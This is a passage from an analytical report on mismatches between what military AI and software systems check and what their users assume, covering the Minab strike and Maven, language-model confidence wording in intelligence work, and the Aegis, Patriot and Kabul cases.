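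If both accounts are right, staff took the lack of a warning to mean that Maven had checked the record and found nothing wrong, but Palantir did not consider that check part of Maven's job. Whatever the contract said about who had to verify the data, a planner could easily assume that a program that combines many sources also compares them. Bloomberg's account, as relayed, does not explain why staff expected Maven to check the record or how many of them did.

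Palantir had also described the role of AI in the war in much broader terms. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV in March that people would remember the first large-scale operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). A planner who hears an operation described this way could well expect the software to check more than it does. The company did not contradict itself, because software can drive a campaign without verifying its data, and the interview came after the strike, so it could not have misled the people who planned it.

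Albergotti describes a procedure that could have made such an expectation especially dangerous. In the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers normally check each target. If they notice an anomaly, they can send the target for computer analysis, which compares satellite images to find changes. So a person had to suspect a change before anyone ran the software best suited to finding one. A reviewer who waited for the software to flag a change would have received no warning, however good the software was. Albergotti's sources were describing common practice and did not know whether anyone had requested this analysis for Minab.

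### Silence from other people

Reviewers also draw conclusions when their colleagues don't object. The New Indian Express reported that the target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders, and that confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. A lawyer who saw no objection from the imagery specialists might well have assumed that they had studied recent pictures.

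Several reviews add much less protection when they all rely on the same source. Suppose each of five reviewers would catch half of all mistaken targets. If they worked independently, all five would miss about 1 mistake in 32. If they all relied on the same database entry, they could miss nearly half, almost as many as one reviewer alone.

Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm might have objected to the strike on the Minab site, but The New Indian Express reports that the team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody on it reviewed the site beforehand. The Decoder describes another check, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence but is optional. It is unclear whether anyone carried it out, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. A commander who agreed might have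 assumed that it had taken place.

### Human error and haste

Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI for the strike. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in the satellite images and had not updated the target database with public information about the school that an internet search could have found. His article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg's report, so the sources were answering early suspicions that AI had chosen the school. They did not address what staff had expected Maven to catch.

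Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He was right that commands have this duty, but relying on a check that does not exist is also a human error, and the people who build a system and the organisations that field it can make that error more or less likely.

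In October, Sankar went further and told CBS News that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that human error was the likely cause, though he advised waiting for the final investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. His company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the inquiry's findings.

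The pace of the operation may have mattered as much as any misunderstanding. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that there had been only days to assess and approve them because the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault after negotiations collapsed. Planners who knew that Maven did not check its sources might still have had no time to check them.

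Sankar told CBS that AI makes safety checks more consistent, and that one person could now do in four hours what had taken 50 people two weeks. At 40 hours a week each, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. If the figure applies to work on targets, it may not account for an unwritten safeguard. Some of the 50 people would have looked at the images for other reasons, and one of them might have noticed the playground.

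The Pentagon's report could show what Central Command had told its staff about Maven's checks and whether anyone had asked for a comparison of images. The Straits Times reported in October that officials intended to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*, by Paro and Yirak, says the report was still unreleased in late November. A defence bill before the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

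### The checks that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. Sankar said the additional AI double-checks "more of the work outside the process that we own". His wording suggests that Maven had previously checked little or none of this work, which fits the company's earlier statement about its responsibilities. His statement does not prove that the new tools would have saved the school.

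That would have depended on what information they had. A tool that compared only the records in the target database might have found them consistent, because the analyst's 2019 note was elsewhere. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. This would probably have had a better chance, since the school was visible online.

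The new tools also change what Maven's silence means. If a target isn't flagged, the software should now have checked the sources it covers and either found no error or missed one. Staff need to know which sources those are and how often the tools miss errors, but Palantir's published statements don't include a hit rate. A planner who lacks those details may trust Maven's silence more than before without knowing how reliable it is.

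Many people could face that problem. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the US military was using Maven in every regional command by March 2026. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection. That emphasis could encourage users to expect still more from Palantir's checks.

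### Accuracy figures and the Airwars study

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven measure how well it recognises objects in images. Military Times reports that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put its accuracy at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures may not describe the 2026 version. They also have little bearing on Minab, where the building was plainly visible but people were mistaken about what it was.

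Missed targets matter more when planners search an area for vehicles or people. If a system misses many targets, an unmarked map could be weak evidence that the area is empty. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged. A system may also give no warning that it is unreliable. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence.

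A system can detect an object correctly without showing whether the people there are civilians or fighters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes an incident during the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and badly wounded a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software had established only that there was a vehicle, and the lack of any sign of civilians did not show that the men were fighters.

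The same study examines Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars compared strikes attributed to American forces in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
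| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but chance could explain a change that small.

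The rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. SpaceWar, citing Amnesty, reports that American strikes surged in April 2017, after Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Nation explains that a target no longer had to pose a threat to the United States and that strikes needed less vetting by other agencies. This change came about eight months before the end of the first period, so all of the second period came after it. The looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike without any contribution from Maven.

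The counts are in dispute. In 2020 Airwars estimated that American strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military admitted two deaths, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new minimum for just four of those years is 104, so Airwars has presumably revised its records or its method since 2020.

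Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims it did, because a large improvement should have been visible in these figures. But the comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase, or rule out that harm would have been greater without it. Researchers would first need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

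## Confident wording from language models in intelligence work

When a system gives no warning, users have to guess what it checked. An analyst who asks a language model, the software behind chatbots, to summarise shipping reports gets several clear sentences in a steady tone, and she may take that tone as a sign that the summary is right.

A language model can produce polished prose whether or not the reports support it. A colleague who writes a precise, well-ordered page has usually read the material, and one who hasn't tends to write vaguely, but a model's paragraph about a ship that never entered the port can read just like a correct one. Unlike a face recognition score, which at least looks like a measurement, the paragraph looks like the work of a careful person. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists plausible but false text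 among the problems that the US military's usual measures of technical readiness miss.

### Internal, expressed and inferred certainty

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. If a question has four answers labelled A to D, researchers can read off the probability of each letter, which is the model's internal probability for that answer. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds, from "I am not sure" to a flat statement. Inferred certainty is how likely the reader thinks it is that the answer is right. Chatbots don't normally display internal probabilities, so readers have to judge by the wording.

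*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example in which a model's internal probability for its answer is 0.46. A reader who sees only the model's explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

A model's internal probability can be too high or too low, and it often reflects how likely the wording is rather than how likely the claim is to be true. If a model writes that an attack is "unlikely", a high probability for that word shows only that the word fits the preceding text, not that the model has estimated the chance of an attack. A long summary also contains many claims, and no single number covers them all.

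### What "likely" means in an intelligence report

Intelligence services had trouble with words for probability long before chatbots. A US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant very different odds by it, from about 20 to 80 percent.

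The United States and Britain now tie words for likelihood to numerical ranges. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives the American ranges. It comes from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British scale, called the Probability Yardstick.

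| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
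| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Even close allies like the United States and Britain use different words for the same odds. An American analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 40 percent should call it "unlikely", while a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying.

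Both countries also separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. She can also judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one source. The American directive forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could confuse the two. The National Intelligence University notes that unexplained confidence language appeared in the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

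When "likely" appears in a language model's output, it may not correspond to a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Models learn from news stories, company reports and many other texts written by people who never saw either scale. A model might also copy "likely" from a foreign ministry's press release into a summary, where an American official would read it as an analyst's estimate. An integrator could add the official table to the model's instructions, but the model might then use the official terms without a sound estimate behind them.

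An agency could test whether a model uses "likely" accurately by collecting many statements the model labeled "likely" and checking whether 55 to 80 percent of them came true. In intelligence work, the answers can take years to emerge, and some never do.

Human analysts don't always follow the scale either. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief says they are "quite unlikely" to consult it, and defines that phrase as less than 30 percent of the time, which matches neither country's scale. But an official can ask an analyst what odds she had in mind. A chatbot would answer the same question by generating more text, and Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which models' stated confidence was less accurate than their internal probabilities.

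### What readers infer from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured inferred certainty with 301 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read 40 questions with explanations from one of three models, and estimated the chance that each of the model's answers was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in three lengths.

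The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the differences, so zero is perfect. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

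| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, default wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal probability | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal probability | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

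When the models used their default wording, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better, so the models contained useful information that their wording did not convey.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of internal probabilities, so they included many hard questions. GPT-4o got 63 percent of the chosen questions right, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample. A reader who expected its usual performance would have been too confident. The choice of questions would not explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

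Longer explanations made people more confident. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest. An analyst who asks a chatbot for more detail may therefore become more confident in its answer without being better able to judge whether it is right.

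The results for matched wording are promising but less direct than the table suggests, because no group of participants saw only matched wording. Instead, the researchers kept only the existing ratings where the wording happened to fit the internal probability, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. They also picked the cut-off points that worked best on the same data, which tends to make results look better than they are. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.20 and discrimination of 0.65, which is still better than with the default wording, but by a smaller margin.

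Participants who judged the model's accuracy better did not answer more questions correctly. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy, probably because someone who knows no physics can learn that an answer is doubtful and still not know the right one. Intelligence analysts might do better, since they often know the subject and can look for another source.

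The altered explanations also show that a caveat can mean little. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to write as if unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A short version ended by naming a different answer as correct. The model had produced reasons to fit the tone it was told to use, so an analyst who studied such a caveat would learn only about that instruction.

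Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons default explanations sound too certain. Builders train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has already written an answer may also produce text that supports it. The experiments did not test either reason.

The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025), but the models it tested are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. If newer models are right more often, readers who believe every answer will be wrong less often, but they may also get less practice at noticing errors. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report for the US Department of Energy, discusses how models should express uncertainty to analysts in high-stakes work.

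### How senior officials responded

British officials were much more sceptical than these volunteers in a study commissioned by the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, and ran an exercise on election security with 16 senior officials. The officials received invented results from a plausible AI classifier. They questioned these results far more closely than they would other intelligence and were unwilling to take high-stakes action on them alone. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. One participant felt too ignorant about AI to make any decision.

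This doesn't show that officials are immune to confident prose. They knew that the intelligence came from AI and that researchers were watching them. A classifier's output is also more obviously machine-made than a well-written paragraph. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more familiar.

The study proposes that analysts translate technical measures into language officials already know. An analyst would reduce a model's error rates and other test results to two measures, its accuracy and its past consistency, and combine these into one rating. The rating would help her choose a Yardstick term and write the accompanying statement of confidence, and she would remain responsible for the wording.

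The method suits a classifier that does one job and has known error rates. A language model is harder to rate because its accuracy changes with the question, so a good record on summarising port reports is weak evidence of how well it forecasts attacks. As with the "95 percent accurate" scanner, the analyst could not treat the model's accuracy as the likelihood of the event.

### Labels on machine-generated intelligence

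Participants in Hughes and colleagues' study generally thought that most final reports need to include little about AI beyond the fact that analysts used it. They thought even that might be unnecessary if AI played only a minor role, such as helping to corroborate a source. One concern was that details about a tool could lead officials to give it too much weight.

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, labels products that machines make without human involvement. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in 2025 that the agency had begun to circulate these products in a standard template that makes their origin clear. Federal News Network reports that US agencies now also have a standard for citing open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI.

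This kind of label describes where a product came from, but a commander mainly wants to know whether it is right. He might dismiss a correct count of aircraft because a machine made it, or trust a wrong one because he thinks machines have no bias. An error rate for that type of product would help him more, if the agency had measured it on similar images.

Labels also affect how people read unlabeled products. If only fully automated products carry the label, an official may assume that a person wrote and checked the rest, much as some planners reportedly assumed that Maven had checked its records. But an analyst could have pasted in a chatbot's paragraph after a quick glance. The Belfer Center (2024) wants Directive 203 updated to make clear who is responsible for the analysis, which would at least tell the official whom to contact.

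### When a staff officer builds the agent

Chatbots have spread well beyond the intelligence agencies. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. Staff have since begun to build agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps, such as searching files and drafting a report. Building one can be as simple as writing instructions and attaching documents.

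The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, objects to the military's haste in adopting AI. Its paper *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) urges Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical work unless it has safeguards and has passed careful tests. HFES cites research in which language models made up facts and summarised information poorly. Some of that research used models from 2024 or earlier, so current error rates may be lower. HFES also wants the tests to cover whether people can detect the AI's errors. This demand is harder to dismiss, because even a more accurate model makes some errors.

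Suppose a captain builds an agent that reads overnight reports and writes a paragraph on threats to a port. She connects it to three of the five sources her unit uses, because the other two need a separate login, and tells it to be brief and avoid hedging. The next morning, a dozen colleagues read that there is "no significant threat to the port".

The company that trained the model is still its builder, but the captain built the agent. Her instruction removed the hedges, and her choice of sources limited what the agent could find. She is also the agent's integrator, and an end user whenever she reads the paragraph herself. She remembers that two of the five sources are missing and reads the sentence with that in mind, but her colleagues may think it covers all five.

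The captain knows what her colleagues need far better than a company's designers would, and they can ask her questions in person. But she probably knows little about how the model produces its wording, and the company doesn't know that her agent exists. For systems that advise on going to war, Müller and colleagues recommend that builders, integrators and users agree on a specification, followed by rigorous testing, user training and continuing maintenance. The captain could finish her agent in an afternoon without realizing that she had skipped these steps.

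Browne and Bailey propose that the military check whether users understand an AI system's limits, track the system's versions and monitor it once it is in use. They were writing about combat systems, and the full process would be excessive for one office's morning summary. But the captain could easily list the agent's sources at the top of each paragraph and compare a week of its summaries with the original reports.

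Without such a record, the captain's successor may not know about the missing sources, and a colleague may copy the agent, including its instruction to avoid hedging, for another port. The company may also update the model, so that the same instructions produce different wording. One morning the paragraph might call an attack "unlikely" instead of reporting no significant threat, and readers could think the threat to the port had changed. Under Directive 203, analysts should explain how a major judgement has changed since their last report, but here the wording would have changed without anyone making a new judgement.

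## How mismatch arises while systems are bought and built

The captain who built an agent for her port reports could have asked colleagues down the corridor how they understood its sentences, but the engineers who built Aegis and Patriot rarely had such easy access to users. In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *McCain* accidents partly to this distance between builders and users, and to the order in which the Pentagon buys software.

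### Early choices and late users

Ding argues that designers make most safety-relevant decisions while they are still working out what the system should do. He cites a 1984 study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90 percent of such decisions at this stage. The figure may be too old to apply to modern software, but the general point seems plausible. Once a scanner's designers decide that it will draw a box and show no score, the screen layout and the training course both follow from that choice.

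The Pentagon has traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which the builder finishes each stage before starting the next: requirements, design, programming, testing and delivery to the troops. Users mostly get to comment during testing, near the end. A 2010 National Research Council report, which Ding quotes, found that users' participation in the Pentagon's information technology projects was often "too little and too late". In iterative, or agile, development, the builder gives users an early working version, watches how they use it, changes it and repeats the cycle.

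When users comment late, designers may not discover that a display confuses its users or that crews will run the system in conditions nobody planned for. Either problem can produce a mismatch directly. Testers may also find a fault so late in the design that repairing it costs too much, and the system then goes into service with the fault. This produces a mismatch when nobody tells the crew about the fault, as with the aircraft that Patriot misclassified.

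Ding argues that waterfall development survives because large contractors hold lucrative contracts written around it and senior procurement officials have worked with it throughout their careers.

### Aegis, Patriot and the McCain's bridge

RCA developed Aegis under a military software standard that limited how much designers and users could revise the specification together. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted the system to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, told Ding that the company wrote a requirements document and sent it to the Navy, which then met with the company once, for a few hours.

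Jaffe's managers had reasonable objections to the display. Screen space was limited, operators already had a lot to read, and the width of the radar's beam could make the calculated rate of climb unreliable. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe replied that the Navy's comments came from senior officers on the project staff who had never operated such systems. If he is right, more time with the same officers might not have helped much.

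The Navy could also have found the problem in testing. Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticised the Aegis tests in a report published three weeks after the shootdown. Some tests took place on land, without real missile firings. In others, threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test area alerted the crew that an attack was about to begin. A crew that knows an attack is coming hardly needs to interpret its display, so these tests could easily have failed to reveal a misleading display.

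Patriot's users tested an early interface, and it failed. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, told Ding that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls the process an "irreversible waterfall", in which most serious evaluation happens just before formal reviews, when designers can change very little.

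His own history of Patriot, however, places a decisive choice after development, when the Army made routine use of an automatic mode that the designers had provided. Hawley's early studies suggested that this mode, inherited from Safeguard, was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. The Army became very confident in it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on it would lead to trouble, but his warning had no effect.

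The *McCain*'s bridge system goes back to a contract that the Navy announced with Northrop Grumman in 2008. According to Ding, the modernisation effort never consulted the Navy's own human factors specialists, whose job is to fit equipment to the people who use it. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens, which it could have learned years earlier by asking them. The Navy announced that it would add the physical throttles its crews wanted, so Ding seems too harsh in seeing no evidence that users will have a say in the redesign. But one survey is much less than regular contact between crews and designers.

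### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and examined only that patch of sky. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert before it could use them. It could hold only 24 binary digits, and binary notation cannot express one tenth exactly, so each conversion was slightly wrong. The error grew with the count, and therefore with the time since someone had last restarted the system:

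shift of the search area = speed of the missile × error in the time

GAO's figures imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours since restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a battery had been running for about 20 hours, the missile fell outside the area the computer was searching. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

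Patriot's designers built it to move around Europe, stay in one place for only a few hours and shoot down aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, however, it operated day and night from a fixed position, against missiles that flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run the system for that long, but they still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting. They did not say how long that was, because they thought no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

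The mismatch was over the meaning of "very long." The phrase was useful only if crews took it to mean anything approaching 20 hours, a figure the officials could have calculated from the Israeli data by simple proportion. A crew on round-the-clock duty could take it to mean weeks. An instruction to restart the system every eight hours would have kept the error small, since a restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

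The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, according to GAO. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that the tape carrying it was in Saudi Arabia by 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape spent two days travelling within the country.

Ding attributes Dhahran to a gap between Army users and software contractors, and says a better Army culture could not have prevented it. GAO's account supports only part of this. Raytheon designed the software, but Army officials misjudged how crews were using it. American commanders had also refused to attach portable data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so the Army depended on Israeli recordings to learn how the weapon behaved. The project office modified the software six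 times during the conflict, so the Army could revise it quickly, but it knew too little about how its crews were using it. A clearer message to crews would have been an organisational remedy, although even a correctly aimed radar would not have guaranteed an interception.

### Kabul, 2021

Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when aircraft flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. Planners assigned arrival and departure slots using a tool from Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, which develops programs by repeatedly trying them with users. Kessel Run had taken over from a modernisation programme that was awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006 and still had little contact with users a decade after setting its requirements.

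The tool had not been designed for so many flights, and it began to fail intermittently as the number grew. Within 12 hours, engineers had added computing capacity and fitted the missions into a more compact display. They tried out the changes on a separate copy while liaison officers, some on the ground, relayed what the planners needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, told Ding that such a quick repair would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

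The case shows that close contact with users can speed up a repair under pressure. It is weaker evidence about mismatch, because the planners could see that the tool was not loading, whereas the *Vincennes* crew thought they were reading their displays correctly. Kessel Run was also part of the Air Force, so its advantage may have come from both its method and sharing an employer with its users. Ding acknowledges that one operation cannot establish a safety record, and that a mistake in Kabul might have sent an aircraft off without refuelling support, which is much less dangerous than firing at an airliner.

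### Two rival explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable, in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. In 1979, for example, American warning computers falsely showed a major Soviet attack after a circuit failed briefly just as training data entered the system. Organisations struggle to manage such systems because tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires people on site who can improvise.

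Patriot's "ghost track", which came from an interaction between neighbouring radars, fits this theory well. The Tornado shootdown fits it less well, because the Army already knew that the friend-or-foe identification was weak. Ding makes a similar point about the changed track numbers on the *Vincennes*. One account calls the confusion a freak occurrence, but a researcher who studied the case told Ding that such risks were well established.

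Supporters of high reliability theory are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines and found organisations that ran dangerous equipment with few accidents. These organisations learn from small failures and defer to experienced operators, even when that means going around the official procedure. On this view, the Navy and the Army could have prevented the accidents with better-prepared crews. Ding replies that a good crew still has to work with the display it receives. He adds that Captain Sanchez of the *McCain* made the ship less safe when he went around the normal procedure by choosing backup mode. This is a weak counterexample because the theory's supporters recommend deferring to people who know the equipment well, and Sanchez did not fully understand the normal mode.

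Hawley, Ding's main source on Patriot, accepts parts of all three explanations. He blames the waterfall approach, calls mistakes like those of 2003 "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, and says that Patriot units did not qualify as high-reliability organisations. Ding accounts for this by treating development as an earlier cause, which can make a system too complex or leave its crew unable to manage it. This is sensible, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because evidence for either rival explanation can then also support his. An accident with a system that builders and users had developed closely together would be a better test.

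### What the cases can support

All three of Ding's main accident cases involve waterfall development, and his one success case involves iterative development. He does not examine waterfall systems that worked safely or iterative ones that failed. A GAO review from the early 1990s found that ill-defined requirements and flawed testing were recurring problems in defence software. If most military systems had these problems, an investigator would find them in the history of almost any system that had an accident, whether or not they had contributed to it.

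Ding chose these accidents because other writers treat them as standard examples of the rival theories, so they are a hard test of whether his own theory adds anything. It does, because it explains why the *Vincennes* had no altitude trend on its displays, which the rival theories mostly do not address. But we cannot tell from these cases how much a waterfall process raises the chance of an accident.

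Hindsight affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Jaffe spoke to Ding in 2023, about half a century after the arguments he described. After a disaster, someone can often find an engineer who objected to the design, but nobody interviews the engineers whose objections proved needless. GAO's interviews about the Aegis tests are stronger evidence because they took place before the shootdown. So is Hawley's warning about Patriot, which he wrote 11 years before the deaths. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the warning had predicted everything that happened.

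Hawley himself is more modest. He thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error a design will cause, but not when or how often those errors will occur. He also thinks specialists give better advice once a prototype exists. That is a good argument for iterative development, and it does not depend on Ding's choice of cases.

### Learned models

The designers of Aegis could have written a requirement that the system show whether an aircraft is climbing, then checked that it did. For a scanner that learns from images, the choice of training images largely replaces such a requirement. That choice is one of the early safety decisions, and the officers who know what travellers carry may have no say in it. Browne and Bailey give the example of a vision system that was trained mostly on desert terrain and struggles in a jungle.

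The Pentagon rates the readiness of new technology on a nine-point scale, where level 7 means a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey object that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They think a model may need thousands of simulated missions before anyone can have well-founded confidence in it, which takes more time and money than a single demonstration.

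Even thorough testing describes the model only as it was at the time. If the builder retrains the scanner's software, a score of 0.3 may turn out to be a real weapon more or less often than before, although the red box looks the same. The predictive value can also change without an update, because travellers start carrying new devices or smugglers learn what the scanner misses. Iterative development lets the builder respond to these changes, but officers' experience with the old version can then mislead them about the new one.

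Integrators change the system too, and the builder's tests will not cover every combination of model, camera and threshold. Browne and Bailey warn that the military may be unable to inspect or update what it has bought if the contract does not give it enough rights to the model and its data.

Iterative development depends on builders watching people use the system, which secrecy can prevent. A company whose engineers lack clearance can release a new version every month and still learn little about how the system is used in the field. Kessel Run had liaison officers among its users, and the Patriot office had Israeli recordings. A builder that has neither may have to rely on invented test data and second-hand complaints.

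Designers can look for some misreadings before they have field data. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes drawing a diagram of who does what and marking every point where information passes between person and machine. At each point, analysts ask whether the user will treat the output as the designer intended. They also ask how the output could go wrong, for example by changing sharply after a tiny change in the input, and trace the effects through the rest of the diagram.

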